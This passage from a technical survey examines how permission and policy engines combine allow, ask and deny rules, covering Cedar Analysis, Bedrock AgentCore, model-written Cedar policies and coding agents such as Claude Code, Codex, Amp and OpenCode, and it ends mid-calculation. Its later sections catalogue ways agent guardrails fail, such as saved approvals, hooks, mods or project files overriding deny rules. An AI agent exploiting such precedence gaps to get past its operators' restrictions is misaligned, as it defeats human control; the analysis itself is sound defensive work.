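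AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, from June 2025, describes a compiler that translates Cedar rules into formulas and a command-line tool that passes them to a solver. Its main example is a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets people view photos they own, and also any image file that isn't private:

$$\text{own} \lor (\text{image} \land \lnot\,\text{private}).$$

A developer splits this into three rules that look equivalent: permit owners, permit access to image files, and forbid access to private files. Together they give

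$$(\text{own} \lor \text{image}) \land \lnot\,\text{private}.$$

To compare the two, the solver looks for a request that satisfies the first formula but not the second. It finds an owner viewing their own private photo. It finds no request that satisfies the second but not the first, so the tool reports that the new policy is "less permissive". The other possible results are "more permissive", "equivalent" and "incomparable", the last meaning that each version allows something the other denies.

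This is change-impact analysis, condensed to one result for each kind of action. It can show that an edit that looks stricter allows more. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule makes an exception for limited-edition products, and an edit restricts the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The agent can now discount an order of 73 limited-edition items, because the exception no longer covers it.

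The tool can also examine a single policy. It makes four kinds of report:

| Name in Cedar Analysis | What it means |
|---|---|
| Shadowed permit | Another permit already allows all the same requests |
| Impossible condition | No request can satisfy the permit |
| Forbid override | A forbid denies everything the permit allows |
| Complete denial | The policy denies every request for some kind of action |

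The first name can mislead readers who know the firewall literature. Firewall researchers would call the "forbid override" shadowing. An extra permit is only redundant, because it agrees with the other permit.

None of the four reports covers a forbid that can never match, although that fault is more dangerous than an impossible permit. The same solver could find it by checking whether any request satisfies the forbid, and AWS describes the tool's checks as a starting point for others to extend. AWS also defines a forbid override in terms of a single forbid, so the definition doesn't apply when two forbids each cancel half of a permit. Cuppens and colleagues found the same weakness in the Firewall Policy Advisor, which compares rules in pairs. The definition also excludes a permit that a forbid cancels only in part. If the shop's permit had covered refunds up to $600, the mistaken forbid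 would have left the agent able to refund $550 but not $50.

### Exceptions to a forbid

The photo example shows the usual objection to deny-overrides, that a permit can't make an exception to a forbid. The owner's permit is still in the file, but it has no effect on private photos. Jana's personal permission failed for the same reason in the study by Reeder and colleagues.

The usual reply is that the author can write the exception into a condition. AWS repairs the photo policy by deleting the forbid and adding "unless the file is private" to the permit for images. The tool then reports that the old and new policies are equivalent.

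That repair has a cost that the comparison cannot reveal. With the forbid gone, privacy depends on the wording of one permit. If a colleague later adds a permit that lets friends view each other's photos, friends will see the private ones. A different repair keeps the forbid and adds "unless the requester owns the photo" to it. Its formula is

$$(\text{own} \lor \text{image}) \land (\lnot\,\text{private} \lor \text{own}),$$

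which simplifies to the original policy. Today the two repairs allow exactly the same requests, but only the second would protect private photos from the friends rule.

The reply works less well when the person who needs the exception can't edit the forbid and has to wait for another team to do it. Exceptions inside conditions also make rules longer and harder to read. But Cedar Analysis would at least flag a permission like Jana's as a forbid override, a warning the participants in the study didn't have.

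### Proofs about the engine and proofs about a policy

"Formally verified" can mean several things in Cedar. AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) explains that AWS wrote a mathematical model of the engine and proved safety and correctness properties of that model. AWS then uses testing, not proof, to check whether the Rust program that customers run gives the same answers as the model.

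Cedar Analysis uses a compiler that AWS wrote in Lean, a language for writing programs and checking proofs about them. In a separate proof, AWS showed that the compiler's formulas match the meaning of the rules. If the analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for every possible request, and if the analysis reports a violation, at least one request violates the property.

Neither proof shows that a customer's policy is right. A single rule that permits everyone to do everything is consistent with every theorem about the engine. To check their own policy, customers need to ask the solver a specific question, such as whether anyone except the owner can ever view a private photo. AWS writes that the toolkit ensures policies "work as intended", but this is true only of the intentions that somebody has checked with the solver.

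### Checks in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its policy feature left preview on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool call against a Cedar policy and denies any call that no permit covers.

AWS's *Schema constraints* describes what policy authors can refer to in a rule. AgentCore builds the schema from the gateway's tool descriptions, so each tool becomes an action. Rules can also refer to the caller's identity and the call's arguments. The validator rejects any rule that names a nonexistent tool or argument. Without this check, a forbid rule with a misspelt tool name would never match.

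After validation, Cedar Analysis looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. When someone attaches policies to a gateway, Cedar Analysis checks the whole set for conflicts and redundancy. Authors can also describe a rule in English for a language model to draft in Cedar, and the model receives the results of the checks so that it can correct its draft.

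Policy authors can override the analysis. In AWS's *CreatePolicy*, the default validation mode rejects a policy if the analyser finds anything wrong, while the other mode, `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, creates it anyway. A separate setting, `LOG_ONLY`, lets an author collect data on a policy's effects before enforcing it. Even a correct policy blocks nothing if an operator forgets to switch it from `LOG_ONLY` to `ACTIVE`.

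The gateway also hides tools from the agent if the policy would always deny them. This prevents futile calls, but it can make an overly broad forbid rule harder to diagnose, because the agent won't try to call a tool it can't see and no refusals will appear in the log.

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so a permit for refunds under $500 allows ten refunds of $400 in a row. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* now documents Dogwood, a language for rules about earlier events in a session, such as requiring an approval before a transfer or keeping total spending under a budget. As in Cedar, the order of the rules doesn't matter, but Dogwood's decisions can depend on the order of events. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar because Cedar's analysis tools do not work on conditions about earlier events. The article also warns that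 a rule that works when calls happen one at a time can fail when an agent makes several at once.

### Policies written by models

Three studies from 2026 tested how well language models write Cedar. Their results differ widely because they define success differently.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. One model drafts the rules. Cedar's tools check them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and other models judge whether they match the original text. The researchers tested their system on an 88-rule safety policy for agents that handle medical records. Hong and colleagues, who wrote that policy, had hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules.

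Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions through their Cedar policy. In one set of 300 sessions, the agent had broken one of the 23 hand-coded rules in 23%, while the Cedar policy blocked something in 57.7%. They attribute the difference to the Cedar policy's wider coverage of the 88 rules. This is plausible, but the policy also blocked between 94% and 100% of the sessions in which the agent tried to change a record, depending on the test. A policy that forbade all changes would have blocked 100% of them. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before changing a record. The replayed agents had no chance to respond to a refusal, so the study measured enforcement but not whether agents could still do their work.

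Its list of rules also includes one named `default_allow`, which accounted for 219 allowed events. If that rule is a broad permit, as its name suggests, the policy allows any action that no forbid rule covers, and it doesn't enforce any requirement that the model failed to translate.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, tried to establish the author's intention before a model writes the policy. Their system breaks the written requirements into small statements, and a person or another model approves each one. Software then calculates a "floor" $L$, the requests that the policy must allow, and a "ceiling" $U$, beyond which it may allow nothing. A policy passes if

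$$L \subseteq \text{Allowed} \subseteq U.$$

In their example, a musician shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, the solver returned a witness in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. The system passes such a witness to the model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy.

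Vatsa and colleagues first tested this on 221 tasks with ready-made floors and ceilings, and two models passed all of them, averaging fewer than three attempts. On a sample of 100 tasks, a model given one attempt and only the schema and the requirement passed 85. It passed 94 with the solver's raw output and more attempts, and all 100 with the explained feedback.

A harder test used 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy that the system never saw. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The solver confirmed that the other 19 policies passed all their checks, but those checks were based on misreadings of the requirements. In 17 of them, the floor required the policy to allow something that the reference denied, which is the more dangerous kind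 of error. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements were more explicit than real documents tend to be, and their experiments don't show how well human reviewers would catch such mistakes.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, asked whether a small model could learn to write correct policies without a solver's help. They describe a mistake that comes easily in a language where rules have no order. In their example, finance managers can pay invoices only in business hours. Each invoice also needs approval, unless the manager is working on the company network. The correct condition is

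$$\text{hours} \land (\text{approved} \lor \text{network}).$$

If an author writes the network exception as a separate permit, the policy becomes

$$(\text{hours} \land \text{approved}) \lor \text{network},$$

and a manager on the company network can pay an unapproved invoice at midnight. The exception has lifted a restriction it was never meant to affect. Neither permit is redundant or impossible, so the standard checks would have nothing to report.

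Zhou and colleagues built a collection of 5,800 requirements with verified policies and kept 375 for testing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar for more than 97% of the test requirements, but only 33.6% and 30.7% of their policies passed every check. Training on verified examples raised the pass rate of a much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, from 2.7% to 42.9%. A second training stage, guided by the solver's failed checks and witnesses, raised it to 46.9%.

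The comparison favours the trained model because it learned from the same kind of data as the test, and AutoCedar generated the checks for both. The model may therefore have learned AutoCedar's interpretation of ambiguous requirements. The larger models' low scores still show that valid Cedar is weak evidence of a correct policy. Feedback helped more than the second stage of training. After the first stage, letting the small model try again with its failed checks and witnesses raised its score from 42.9% to 64%, while telling it only that it had failed added two points.

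### Order independence beyond allow and deny

Some gateways for agents do more than allow or deny a call. They may limit how many records it returns, remove fields from the answer or hold the call for approval. Cedar's set formula says nothing about whether the order of such rules matters. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, prove that it doesn't under five conditions:

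- The platform establishes the agent's identity, and every call and response passes through the gateway.
- The rules and other inputs stay fixed during a decision, and the default is to deny.
- Each stage has a stable meaning. For instance, adding a filter to a search must narrow the whole search.
- The gateway removes or limits a value in a write only where this is known to be safe.
- Outside facts stay fixed during a decision, and a call that is waiting for approval does not reach the tool.

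The third condition is easy to break. If an agent searches for "project A or urgent" and the gateway appends "and not confidential", many query languages parse the combined query as "project A, or (urgent and not confidential)", which returns confidential records from project A. The gateway has to put the agent's search in brackets first, and Millstone and colleagues require it to refuse the call if it can't guarantee the right meaning.

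The proof relies on always taking the strictest result. If one rule caps a search at 100 records and another at 20, the cap is 20. If two rules list the fields an agent may see, the agent sees only the fields on both lists. Denying a call is stricter than holding it for approval, which is stricter than permitting it. These operations give the same result even if the rules are reordered or repeated.

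Order does matter for rules that mask text, because one mask can change the text that the next one searches. The gateway therefore applies masks in a fixed sequence, whatever their order in the file. This makes the result predictable, but the masks may still miss some sensitive values.

Millstone and colleagues also prove that adding a restriction never gives an agent more access, and that an agent's rules can only narrow what the data's owner has allowed. This guarantee does not cover adding a permit to the owner's rules. The theorems concern a mathematical model, and the researchers tested their released software against it.

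In the main comparison, the gateway reduced the share of trials with a forbidden disclosure or action from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share in which the agent fulfilled the request also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. In four trials the agent inferred a protected value that it had never received. Order independence makes a policy's restrictions predictable, but it doesn't stop an agent from inferring protected information from the data it is allowed to see.

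### Moving a policy to an engine with another default

The Cedar formula depends on the default as well as the combining rule. Chernov (2026, *Brain API*) discovered this while building a system that chooses among an agent's possible actions and records the reasons. The prototype matched the published answers in all 42 test cases it could express from a library of rules for Kubernetes, which manages software on groups of servers. Those rules list only what to reject and allow everything else, and Chernov's engine had the same default.

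Cedar's example policies exposed the assumption that requests are allowed by default. In an engine that works this way, a permit has no effect, because the request would go ahead without it. A policy that permits an agent to run `git status` and contains no forbids would let it run every other command too. Even if each rule were translated correctly, the policy would still allow almost everything its author meant to block. The Kubernetes tests could not have revealed this, since they came from a system that also allows by default.

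Chernov changed the engine to support both defaults and compared it with Cedar's own program on 81 requests from a video-streaming example. They agreed on 78, but this overstates the engine's success, because Cedar denied 71 of the requests and a program that denied everything would have matched those. Chernov's engine allowed seven of the ten requests that Cedar allowed and wrongly denied the other three because it could not express their time limits. Its rule language could express only 8 of the 35 conditions in Cedar's example policies, mainly because Cedar rules often compare two things with each other, such as the person making a request and the owner of a file.

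## How coding agents resolve conflicting permission rules

Coding agents read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine. Most offer the same three decisions (allow, ask and deny) in similar settings files, but they differ in their defaults, as Chernov's engine and Cedar did, and in how they choose between conflicting rules. An operator who knows one agent's format can learn to read another's in minutes and still misjudge what the rules do.

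### Agents with a fixed order of decisions

Claude Code uses a version of deny-overrides with three decisions. It checks all the deny rules, then all the ask rules, then all the allow rules, and applies the first match. A rule's position in the file and its specificity don't matter. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for every `aws` command blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command. A broad ask rule overrides a narrow allow rule in the same way.

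When several rules match a command, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, applies the strictest decision, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. "Forbidden" is stricter than "prompt", which is stricter than "allow". Each rule matches the opening words of a command, and the rules cover only commands that Codex tries to run outside its sandbox. OpenAI described the feature as experimental in May 2026, so details may have changed.

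Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent. Zed's *Tool Permissions* puts a few built-in security rules first, followed by the user's deny, confirm and allow patterns, in that order. If nothing matches, Zed uses the tool's default, or a global default if the tool has none. The built-in rules block recursive deletion of critical directories, such as the user's home directory, and no setting can turn them off. Kiro, another coding agent, also ranks deny above ask and ask above allow. It adds a fourth, weakest effect, "evaluate", which leaves the judgement to a classifier.

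Docker's agent reverses Claude Code's order for ask and allow rules. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so an ask rule applies only where no allow rule matches. If a policy has an allow rule for every `git` command and an ask rule for `git push`, Docker's agent will push without asking, whereas Claude Code will ask first. Docker advises users to narrow or remove the allow rule wherever they want a confirmation.

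### Agents in which position or a number decides

Amp uses first-match, which *How We Think About Permissions* describes as checking the rules in order until one matches. Amp's command for adding a rule puts the new rule at the top of the list. The guide first allows all commands for Terraform, a tool that manages servers, and then adds a rule that rejects the destructive ones. The rejection works because it ends up above the allow rule. If a user typed the two rules into the settings in the same order, the allow rule would shadow the rejection.

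Amp also has a "delegate" action, which passes the decision to a program the user writes. The guide's example adds a rule that delegates every tool call. Because the new rule goes to the top, the user's program decides on every call and the rules below have no effect.

In OpenCode and Kilo Code, the last matching rule applies (last-match). OpenCode's *Permissions* and Kilo Code's *Agent Permissions* both tell users to write the broad rule first and the exceptions after it. *Agent Permissions* also shows the wrong order. In its example, a rule allows commands for `uv`, a Python tool, but the next rule makes the agent ask about everything, including `uv` commands. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes last-match for the patterns that determine which file edits need approval.

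A last-match engine can still use deny-overrides to combine several decisions. When one OpenCode operation changes several files, OpenCode looks up the decision for each file and applies the strictest, so one denied file blocks the whole operation. Claude Code, Codex and Kilo Code similarly split a line that joins several commands and block the whole line if a rule denies any of them.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, uses numeric priorities. Google's *Policy engine* lets authors give each rule a number from 0 to 999, and the highest matching number wins. Each rule also belongs to a tier, depending on where it comes from: 1 for built-in defaults, 2 for extensions, 3 for the project, 4 for the user and 5 for the administrator. The engine combines the two numbers:

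$$\text{final priority} = \text{tier} + \frac{\text{priority}}{1000}.$$

The fraction never exceeds 0.999, so no rule can outrank one from a higher tier. Azure's network rules use the opposite order, with the lowest number first.

### One policy in eight agents

Suppose an operator wants an agent to use `git` freely but never push, and to ask about everything else. The operator writes three rules:

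1. Allow every `git` command.
2. Deny `git push`.
3. Ask about every command.

The table shows what happens if the operator copies these rules into each agent in this order. The third request, `npm test`, runs a project's tests. For Gemini CLI, the rules have priorities 100, 200 and 300, as someone used to Azure might number them. The table assumes that a person is present, the sandbox is off and there are no other custom rules.

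| Agent | What decides | `git status` | `git push` | `npm test` | Shadowed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Zed | Deny, then ask, then allow | asks | blocked | asks | allow `git` |
| Codex | Strictest match | runs | blocked | no rule applies | none |
| Docker's agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | runs | blocked | asks | none |
| Amp | First match | runs | runs | asks | deny `git push` |
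| OpenCode, Kilo Code | Last match | asks | asks | asks | allow `git`, deny `git push` |
| Gemini CLI | Highest priority | asks | asks | asks | allow `git`, deny `git push` |

Only Docker's agent does exactly what the operator wanted. Codex comes close, but its patterns must contain at least one word, so the operator can't write a single rule that matches every command and has to rely on other settings for `npm test`.

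Amp is the only agent that pushes without asking. If the operator entered the rules one at a time with Amp's add command, the list would end up in reverse order, with the rule to ask about everything at the top. Amp would then ask about all three requests.

OpenCode, Kilo Code and Gemini CLI ask before pushing, so anyone who answers the prompt can approve a push that the operator wanted to make impossible. In Claude Code and Zed the push stays blocked, but the agent asks the user to approve every `git status`.

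Other session settings can change these results. When nobody is there to answer, Gemini CLI treats an ask as a deny, so it would block all three requests. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, a blanket ask rule for shell commands doesn't apply by default to commands that run inside the sandbox. The agent could then run `git status` and `npm test` without asking, but the deny rule would still block `git push`.

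Each of these agents except perhaps Codex can express the intended policy. In Claude Code and Zed, the operator should leave out the catch-all ask rule, since these agents ask by default. In Amp, the operator should list the deny rule for pushes first, then the allow rule for `git`, then the catch-all ask rule. OpenCode and Kilo Code need the same three rules in reverse order. In Gemini CLI, the deny rule needs the highest priority number and the catch-all ask rule the lowest.

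### Moving a policy to another agent

If someone moves the working Amp list to OpenCode without reversing it, the catch-all ask rule comes last, so OpenCode prompts the operator for every command, including the pushes the list was meant to deny. Moving the OpenCode list to Amp without reversing it has the same result.

The result is worse if the catch-all is an allow. Amp's guide includes a list of rules for people who want the agent to work almost unsupervised. The rules make the agent ask before running commands that look like mass deletion, then allow everything. In OpenCode, the final allow would shadow the ask, and the agent could delete files in bulk without a prompt. One of OpenCode's examples would fail in Amp. It allows the agent to read every file and then denies `.env` files, where programmers often keep passwords. Because Amp applies the first matching rule, the agent could read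 the `.env` files.

A default may not carry over from one agent to another either. Suppose the operator moves the two-rule Claude Code version to OpenCode. That version allows `git`, denies `git push` and relies on the default to ask about the rest. OpenCode also asks when no rule matches, but every OpenCode agent starts with a base policy whose first rule allows everything, so in practice a rule always matches. `npm test` and any other command outside `git` would run without a prompt.

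Defaults can also change from one version to the next. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents in July and found that OpenCode allowed most actions by default, while a second version of its permission engine denied them by default. By late November, OpenCode's documentation for version 2 described a base policy that allowed most actions.

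Software can do some of the translation. TanStack lets developers write one policy, which adapters convert into each agent's permission format. A correct adapter must preserve the policy's decisions, which may mean reordering the rules or replacing a catch-all rule with a default.

Joshi suggests importing another agent's settings cautiously, by applying the deny and ask rules but holding back the allow rules until the user confirms them, so that none takes effect unnoticed. Ignoring the imported file would be simpler, but the user would lose its deny rules. Under last-match ordering, though, even an imported ask rule can weaken a policy. If a rule that asks about everything comes after the user's own deny rules, the agent will prompt the user about actions those rules would have blocked.

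### Rules from several sources

An agent may take rules from an organisation, a user, a project and the current session. Project files need particular care because the programmer may have downloaded them from a stranger. Joshi describes three ways to handle them. The agent can merge all the rules, which lets a project grant itself permissions. It can accept new permissions only from the user's own files, which is safe but less convenient. Or it can accept a project's permissions after the user has said they trust the folder.

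In Claude Code, a deny rule from any source overrides an allow rule from any other, so users and projects can each block what the other allows. A project's allow rules take effect only after the user trusts the project, but its deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent. An organisation can make its own settings the only source of permission rules.

Anthropic documents one exception to the principle that deny rules always take precedence. Users can install a "mod", an extension that can answer permission checks. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block, unless an organisation manages settings on the machine or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login.

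Codex reads rule files from all its sources and applies the strictest matching rule. Unlike Claude Code, it ignores all of a project's rules, including those that forbid something, until the user trusts the project. Administrators can add their own restrictive rules.

Docker's agent merges the user's personal rules with those in the agent's configuration file, which someone else may have written. A deny from either source takes effect. But an allow overrides an ask, whichever source each comes from. If a user's personal settings ask for confirmation before every push, the user won't be asked if the configuration file allows pushes.

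Docker treats its safety modes differently from its rules. A mode decides what happens to calls that no rule matches, and the user's choice of mode always overrides the author's. "Autonomous" mode also overrides ask rules from either file, so the calls they match go ahead without a prompt. An ask that the user sets during the session still produces a prompt.

OpenCode joins the rules from all its sources into one list. The base policy comes first, then lower-priority configuration, then the global rules and finally the rules for a particular agent. Later sources can therefore loosen or tighten the policy, and an allow rule for one agent overrides a global deny. If an agent starts a custom helper agent, the helper uses its own permissions, which may allow actions its parent's don't, so denying edits only to the parent doesn't deny them to the helper.

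Gemini CLI's tiers can also loosen a policy. Any administrator rule, with a final priority of at least 5.000, overrides every user rule, which can reach only 4.999. If the administrator allows every `git` command, a user cannot deny `git push`, whereas in Claude Code the user's deny would still apply. User rules, which start at 4.000, also override all extension rules, which can reach only 2.999, and this is probably what the user wants. According to Google, the project tier did not work in August 2026, so rules in a project's own policy folder had no effect.

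Under deny-overrides, anyone can add a restriction that nobody else can remove, not even an administrator. Tiers let the administrator allow or deny an action regardless of users' rules. This is useful when a user's rule blocks necessary work, but it means users can't rely on their own restrictions. Joshi describes priorities as "flexible; easy to misorder".

### Where a saved approval goes

When an agent asks for permission, it often offers an "always allow" option. Choosing this option adds a rule to the policy, usually without showing the user the existing rules.

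When a user approves a command, the agent may save a rule that covers more than that command. OpenCode may treat approval of `git status --short` as approval of every `git status` command. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode used a dictionary of about 130 entries to decide how many words of a command to keep. Kiro suggests `git add *` after a request to add one folder, and lets the user edit the pattern. Zed offers an even wider option, which changes the default for the whole tool. If a user chose it when asked about `npm test`, the agent would no longer ask about any terminal command that no pattern matches.

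How far a saved approval can override existing rules depends on the combining rule. Give allow the value 0, ask 1 and deny 2. Under deny-overrides, the decision on a request is the highest value among the matching rules. A saved approval adds a 0, which can't change the maximum unless there were no matching rules before. If $S$ is the set of requests that the saved approval covers, and $M_1, \dots, M_n$ are the sets that the existing rules match, the approval can change decisions only in

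$$S \setminus (M_1 \cup M_2 \cup \dots \cup M_n).$$

The formula doesn't include the approval's position, because the position makes no difference.

Under last-match, suppose the agent inserts the approval just after rule $k$. It then decides every request in $S$ that no later rule matches:

$$S \setminus (M_{k+1} \cup \dots \cup M_n).$$

An approval placed at the end of the list determines the outcome of every request in $S$, including those that an earlier rule denies, because no later rule can override it. If the approval is placed at the beginning, it has no effect because a later catch-all rule matches every request.

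When the last matching rule wins, a saved approval can cause problems at either end of the list. Suppose a policy's only rule is to ask about everything, and a user saves an approval for all `git` commands. If the agent puts the approval above the ask rule, it will keep asking, so the approval has to go below. Later the operator adds a deny on `git push` to the configuration. If the agent loads saved approvals after the configuration, the old approval overrides the new deny, which Joshi lists as a fault to test for. The approval works properly only between the ask and the deny.

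First-match ordering has the same problem in reverse. In a priority system, rules are ranked by number instead of position. If the deny rule on pushes has a final priority of 4.300, a saved approval for `git` at 4.200 does not override it, but one at 4.400 does.

OpenCode avoids the problem by never letting a saved approval override a deny in the configuration, even though the last matching rule otherwise wins. Version 2 keeps these approvals across sessions and applies them to one project, whereas version 1 kept them only until the session ended.

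Claude Code saves an approved command as an allow rule in a local settings file, and Codex adds it to the user's rule file. Which file holds the rule doesn't affect precedence in either agent, because both apply the strictest matching rule. For the same reason, a saved approval can stop only prompts that come from the default. If a written ask rule caused the prompt, the agent will ask again. Under Docker's order of deny, allow, ask, an added allow rule would override an ask rule but not a deny rule.

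Gemini CLI also limits saved approvals by mode. Its modes run from "plan", which is meant for read-only research, through "default" and "autoEdit" to "yolo", which approves everything. An approval that a user saves for all future sessions applies to the current mode and every more permissive one, so an approval from default mode doesn't apply in plan mode, but one from plan mode applies in every mode. Google treats an approval saved in plan mode as a deliberate choice to trust the tool in general. A user who meant only to let the agent look something up during planning may not expect the approval to apply in other modes.

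### Exceptions and misplaced rules

When the last matching rule wins, exceptions are easy to write. In one of Kilo Code's examples, the first rule denies all file edits and the second allows edits to Markdown files. In Claude Code, the same two rules would block every edit. To allow the Markdown edits, the operator would have to leave out the deny rule, and the agent would then by default ask before editing other files instead of refusing. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode denies whatever would otherwise cause a prompt, but it applies to every kind of action, not just edits.

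Claude Code allows exceptions to deny rules for file paths. An operator can deny reading any file whose name ends in `.env`, then add a pattern with an exclamation mark that exempts `sample.env`. The exception has no effect unless it comes after the deny, so order matters for these patterns even in Claude Code. An exception affects only rules from the same source, so a project cannot make an exception to an organisation's deny.

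Making exceptions easy to write also makes misplaced rules more dangerous. Under last-match, one broad allow at the end of the list overrides every deny above it. Under deny-overrides, the comparable mistake is a deny or ask that covers too much, which is easier to notice.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that Claude Code's deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. A user who switches to a more permissive mode because of too many prompts therefore keeps some protection.

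Last-match ordering, in which the last matching rule wins, suits preferences that one person maintains and can reread as a whole. It is a poor way to enforce a limit that has to survive other people's edits, because anyone who can add a later rule can cancel the limit. OpenCode now has a separate policy layer for such limits. The layer applies after the ordered rules and saved approvals have produced a decision, and it can change an allow or an ask into a deny but can never grant access. If an operator denies `git push` in this layer, colleagues can reorder the other rules without undoing the deny.

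## Precedence faults in coding agents and the checks added since

An operator can put every permission rule in the right place and still get the wrong decision, because the engine doesn't always work as documented. Bug reports and changelogs record engines that didn't follow their documented rule order, engines that applied rules nobody had written, and guardrail layers that produced conflicting decisions.

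These are individual reports. A changelog entry shows that a company repaired a fault, but rarely how many people it affected or for how long, and a company with a detailed changelog will seem to have more faults than one without. Nobody appears to have published a count of shadowed rules in agents' policies like those for firewalls and routers, so their frequency is unknown. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests the permission settings that programmers keep in code repositories as a possible source of data. A count based on these would cover projects' shared rules but few of the rules that organisations and users keep on their own machines, so it would miss many cases in which a rule from one source shadows a rule from another.

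### Engines that depart from their documented order

OpenCode uses last-match and recommends putting the catch-all rule first. In issue 24999 on OpenCode's GitHub page, a user of version 1.14.29 describes following this advice with a policy that amounted to:

1. Deny everything.
2. Allow reading.
3. Allow editing and writing in the `src` folder.

The agent should have been able to write a file in `src`, but OpenCode blocked the write. Edits worked only when the user allowed them everywhere, which removed the limit the policy was supposed to set.

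The user concluded, plausibly, that the catch-all deny was overriding the more specific folder rule, but the experiment doesn't prove it. If OpenCode had failed to recognise the file as part of `src`, the folder rule would not have matched, and the deny would have been the last matching rule. Allowing edits everywhere would have worked in either case, because that rule doesn't depend on the path. The user could have tested this by widening the folder rule's pattern from `src/**` to `*` without changing its format. Edits would then have worked if the fault was in the path matching, but not if it was in the precedence.

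Another OpenCode fault has a clearer cause. Version 1 stores rules as entries in a JSON object, and the JSON standard treats the order of such entries as insignificant, although under last-match the order determines the decision. In a code change titled *fix*, the contributor asuffield (2026) explains that OpenCode lost the order when it merged rules from several files. Suppose a user's global file asks about every command and then allows `npm` commands, while a project's file denies every command. The project's rules come later, so the agent should run nothing. But both files have an entry for "every command", and a typical merge leaves that entry in its original place and changes only its value. The result is:

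1. Deny every command.
2. Allow `npm` commands.

The fault let the agent run `npm` commands in a project that denied them. A fix merged on 12 May 2026 keeps each file's rules together and joins the groups in order. A reviewer pointed out that OpenCode still merged its global configuration files the old way, so rules split between those files could still lose their order. OpenCode version 2 replaced the object with an ordered list.

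Claude Code has also departed from its documented order. An ask rule should override an allow rule whatever its source, but according to Anthropic's *Changelog*, a user's allow rules could override an administrator's ask rules until version 2.1.74. So could the list of allowed tools in a skill, a packaged set of instructions for a particular kind of task. An administrator might have required confirmation before every `git push`, and a user with an allow rule for `git` would never have seen the prompt, even though neither had made a mistake.

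A change on 6 November 2026 removed another exception. Claude Code used to ask the user when a session had an ask rule for one exact command and a broader deny rule that also covered it. It now refuses the command (Anthropic, 2026). The old behaviour let the most specific rule win in this case, which the engine's documentation rules out.

### Rules that nobody wrote

In Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, a rule about writing to a path also covers reading from it. In *Permission Implicit Coverage*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports allowing reads and setting writes to "ask" so that the agent could read files freely but would ask before changing them. The agent asked before every read as well, because the implied ask rule for reads overrode the explicit allow rule.

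By the user's account, the documentation describes this coverage, so the engine was working as designed. The trouble is that the design treats permissions and restrictions alike. It is reasonable to assume that an agent allowed to write a file may also read it:

$$\text{may write} \Rightarrow \text{may read}.$$

This is logically equivalent to

$$\text{may not read} \Rightarrow \text{may not write}.$$

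A restriction on reading should therefore also cover writing, but Antigravity did the reverse and applied a restriction on writing to reading. The user proposed that explicit rules override implied ones. That would solve this user's problem, but anyone who set only the rule about writing would still get prompts for reading. Extending only "allow" rules from writing to reading would help in both cases.

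Built-in rules can also shadow users' own rules. Claude Code has a list of web domains from which the agent may fetch pages without asking. Anthropic reports that before version 2.1.162, users' rules for those domains had no effect, so an entry that appeared in none of a user's settings files shadowed even a deny rule. Claude Code also runs a built-in set of read-only commands without a prompt, but users can override this with an ask or deny rule, which is safer.

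A built-in requirement can also override an allow rule. Some tools always need a response from the user, yet their prompts used to offer a "don't ask again" option. Choosing it saved an allow rule that had no effect. *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists the removal of this option among the August changes.

### Layers that disagree

Joshi lists ways in which the layers of an agent's guardrail stack can contradict each other. Several could result from ordinary configuration:

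- A hook approves an action that a deny rule forbids.
- A skill's list of allowed tools overrides a deny rule.
- A project's file loosens the policy through some other setting, such as the default mode or the folders the agent may use.

An operator who checks a project's file only for allow rules would miss the last of these.

Claude Code's changelog lists faults of this kind. One setting lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt, on the reasoning that the sandbox limits the damage. Until version 2.1.34, some commands that ran outside the sandbox could also skip the prompt, even if an ask rule covered them. In October 2026 Anthropic fixed hooks that rely on a model's judgement, after some written as instructions, such as "Block commands that…", had been allowing the actions they were supposed to block.

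Another October change gives operators an option that blocks an action when a command or HTTP hook can't start or takes too long. Unless they turn it on, the action goes ahead, much as the XACML agent deleted a file when the register of legal holds was offline.

Joshi proposes that an engine settle its refusals, including those from deny rules, before it consults the mode, a hook, an automatic checker or a person. A second requirement is that no later layer may turn a refusal or an ask rule into an allow. Joshi's own agent program, Crewroom, passed its tests for the second requirement but fails the first. An engine can do this by consulting a hook early and still letting a later denial win.

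To test the layers together, Joshi suggests trying every combination of rule, mode, hook answer and danger warning, and checking that the strictest refusal always wins. With four possibilities for the rule (deny, ask, allow or none), five modes, four for the hook and two for the warning, there are

$$4 \times 5 \times 4 \times 2 = 160$$

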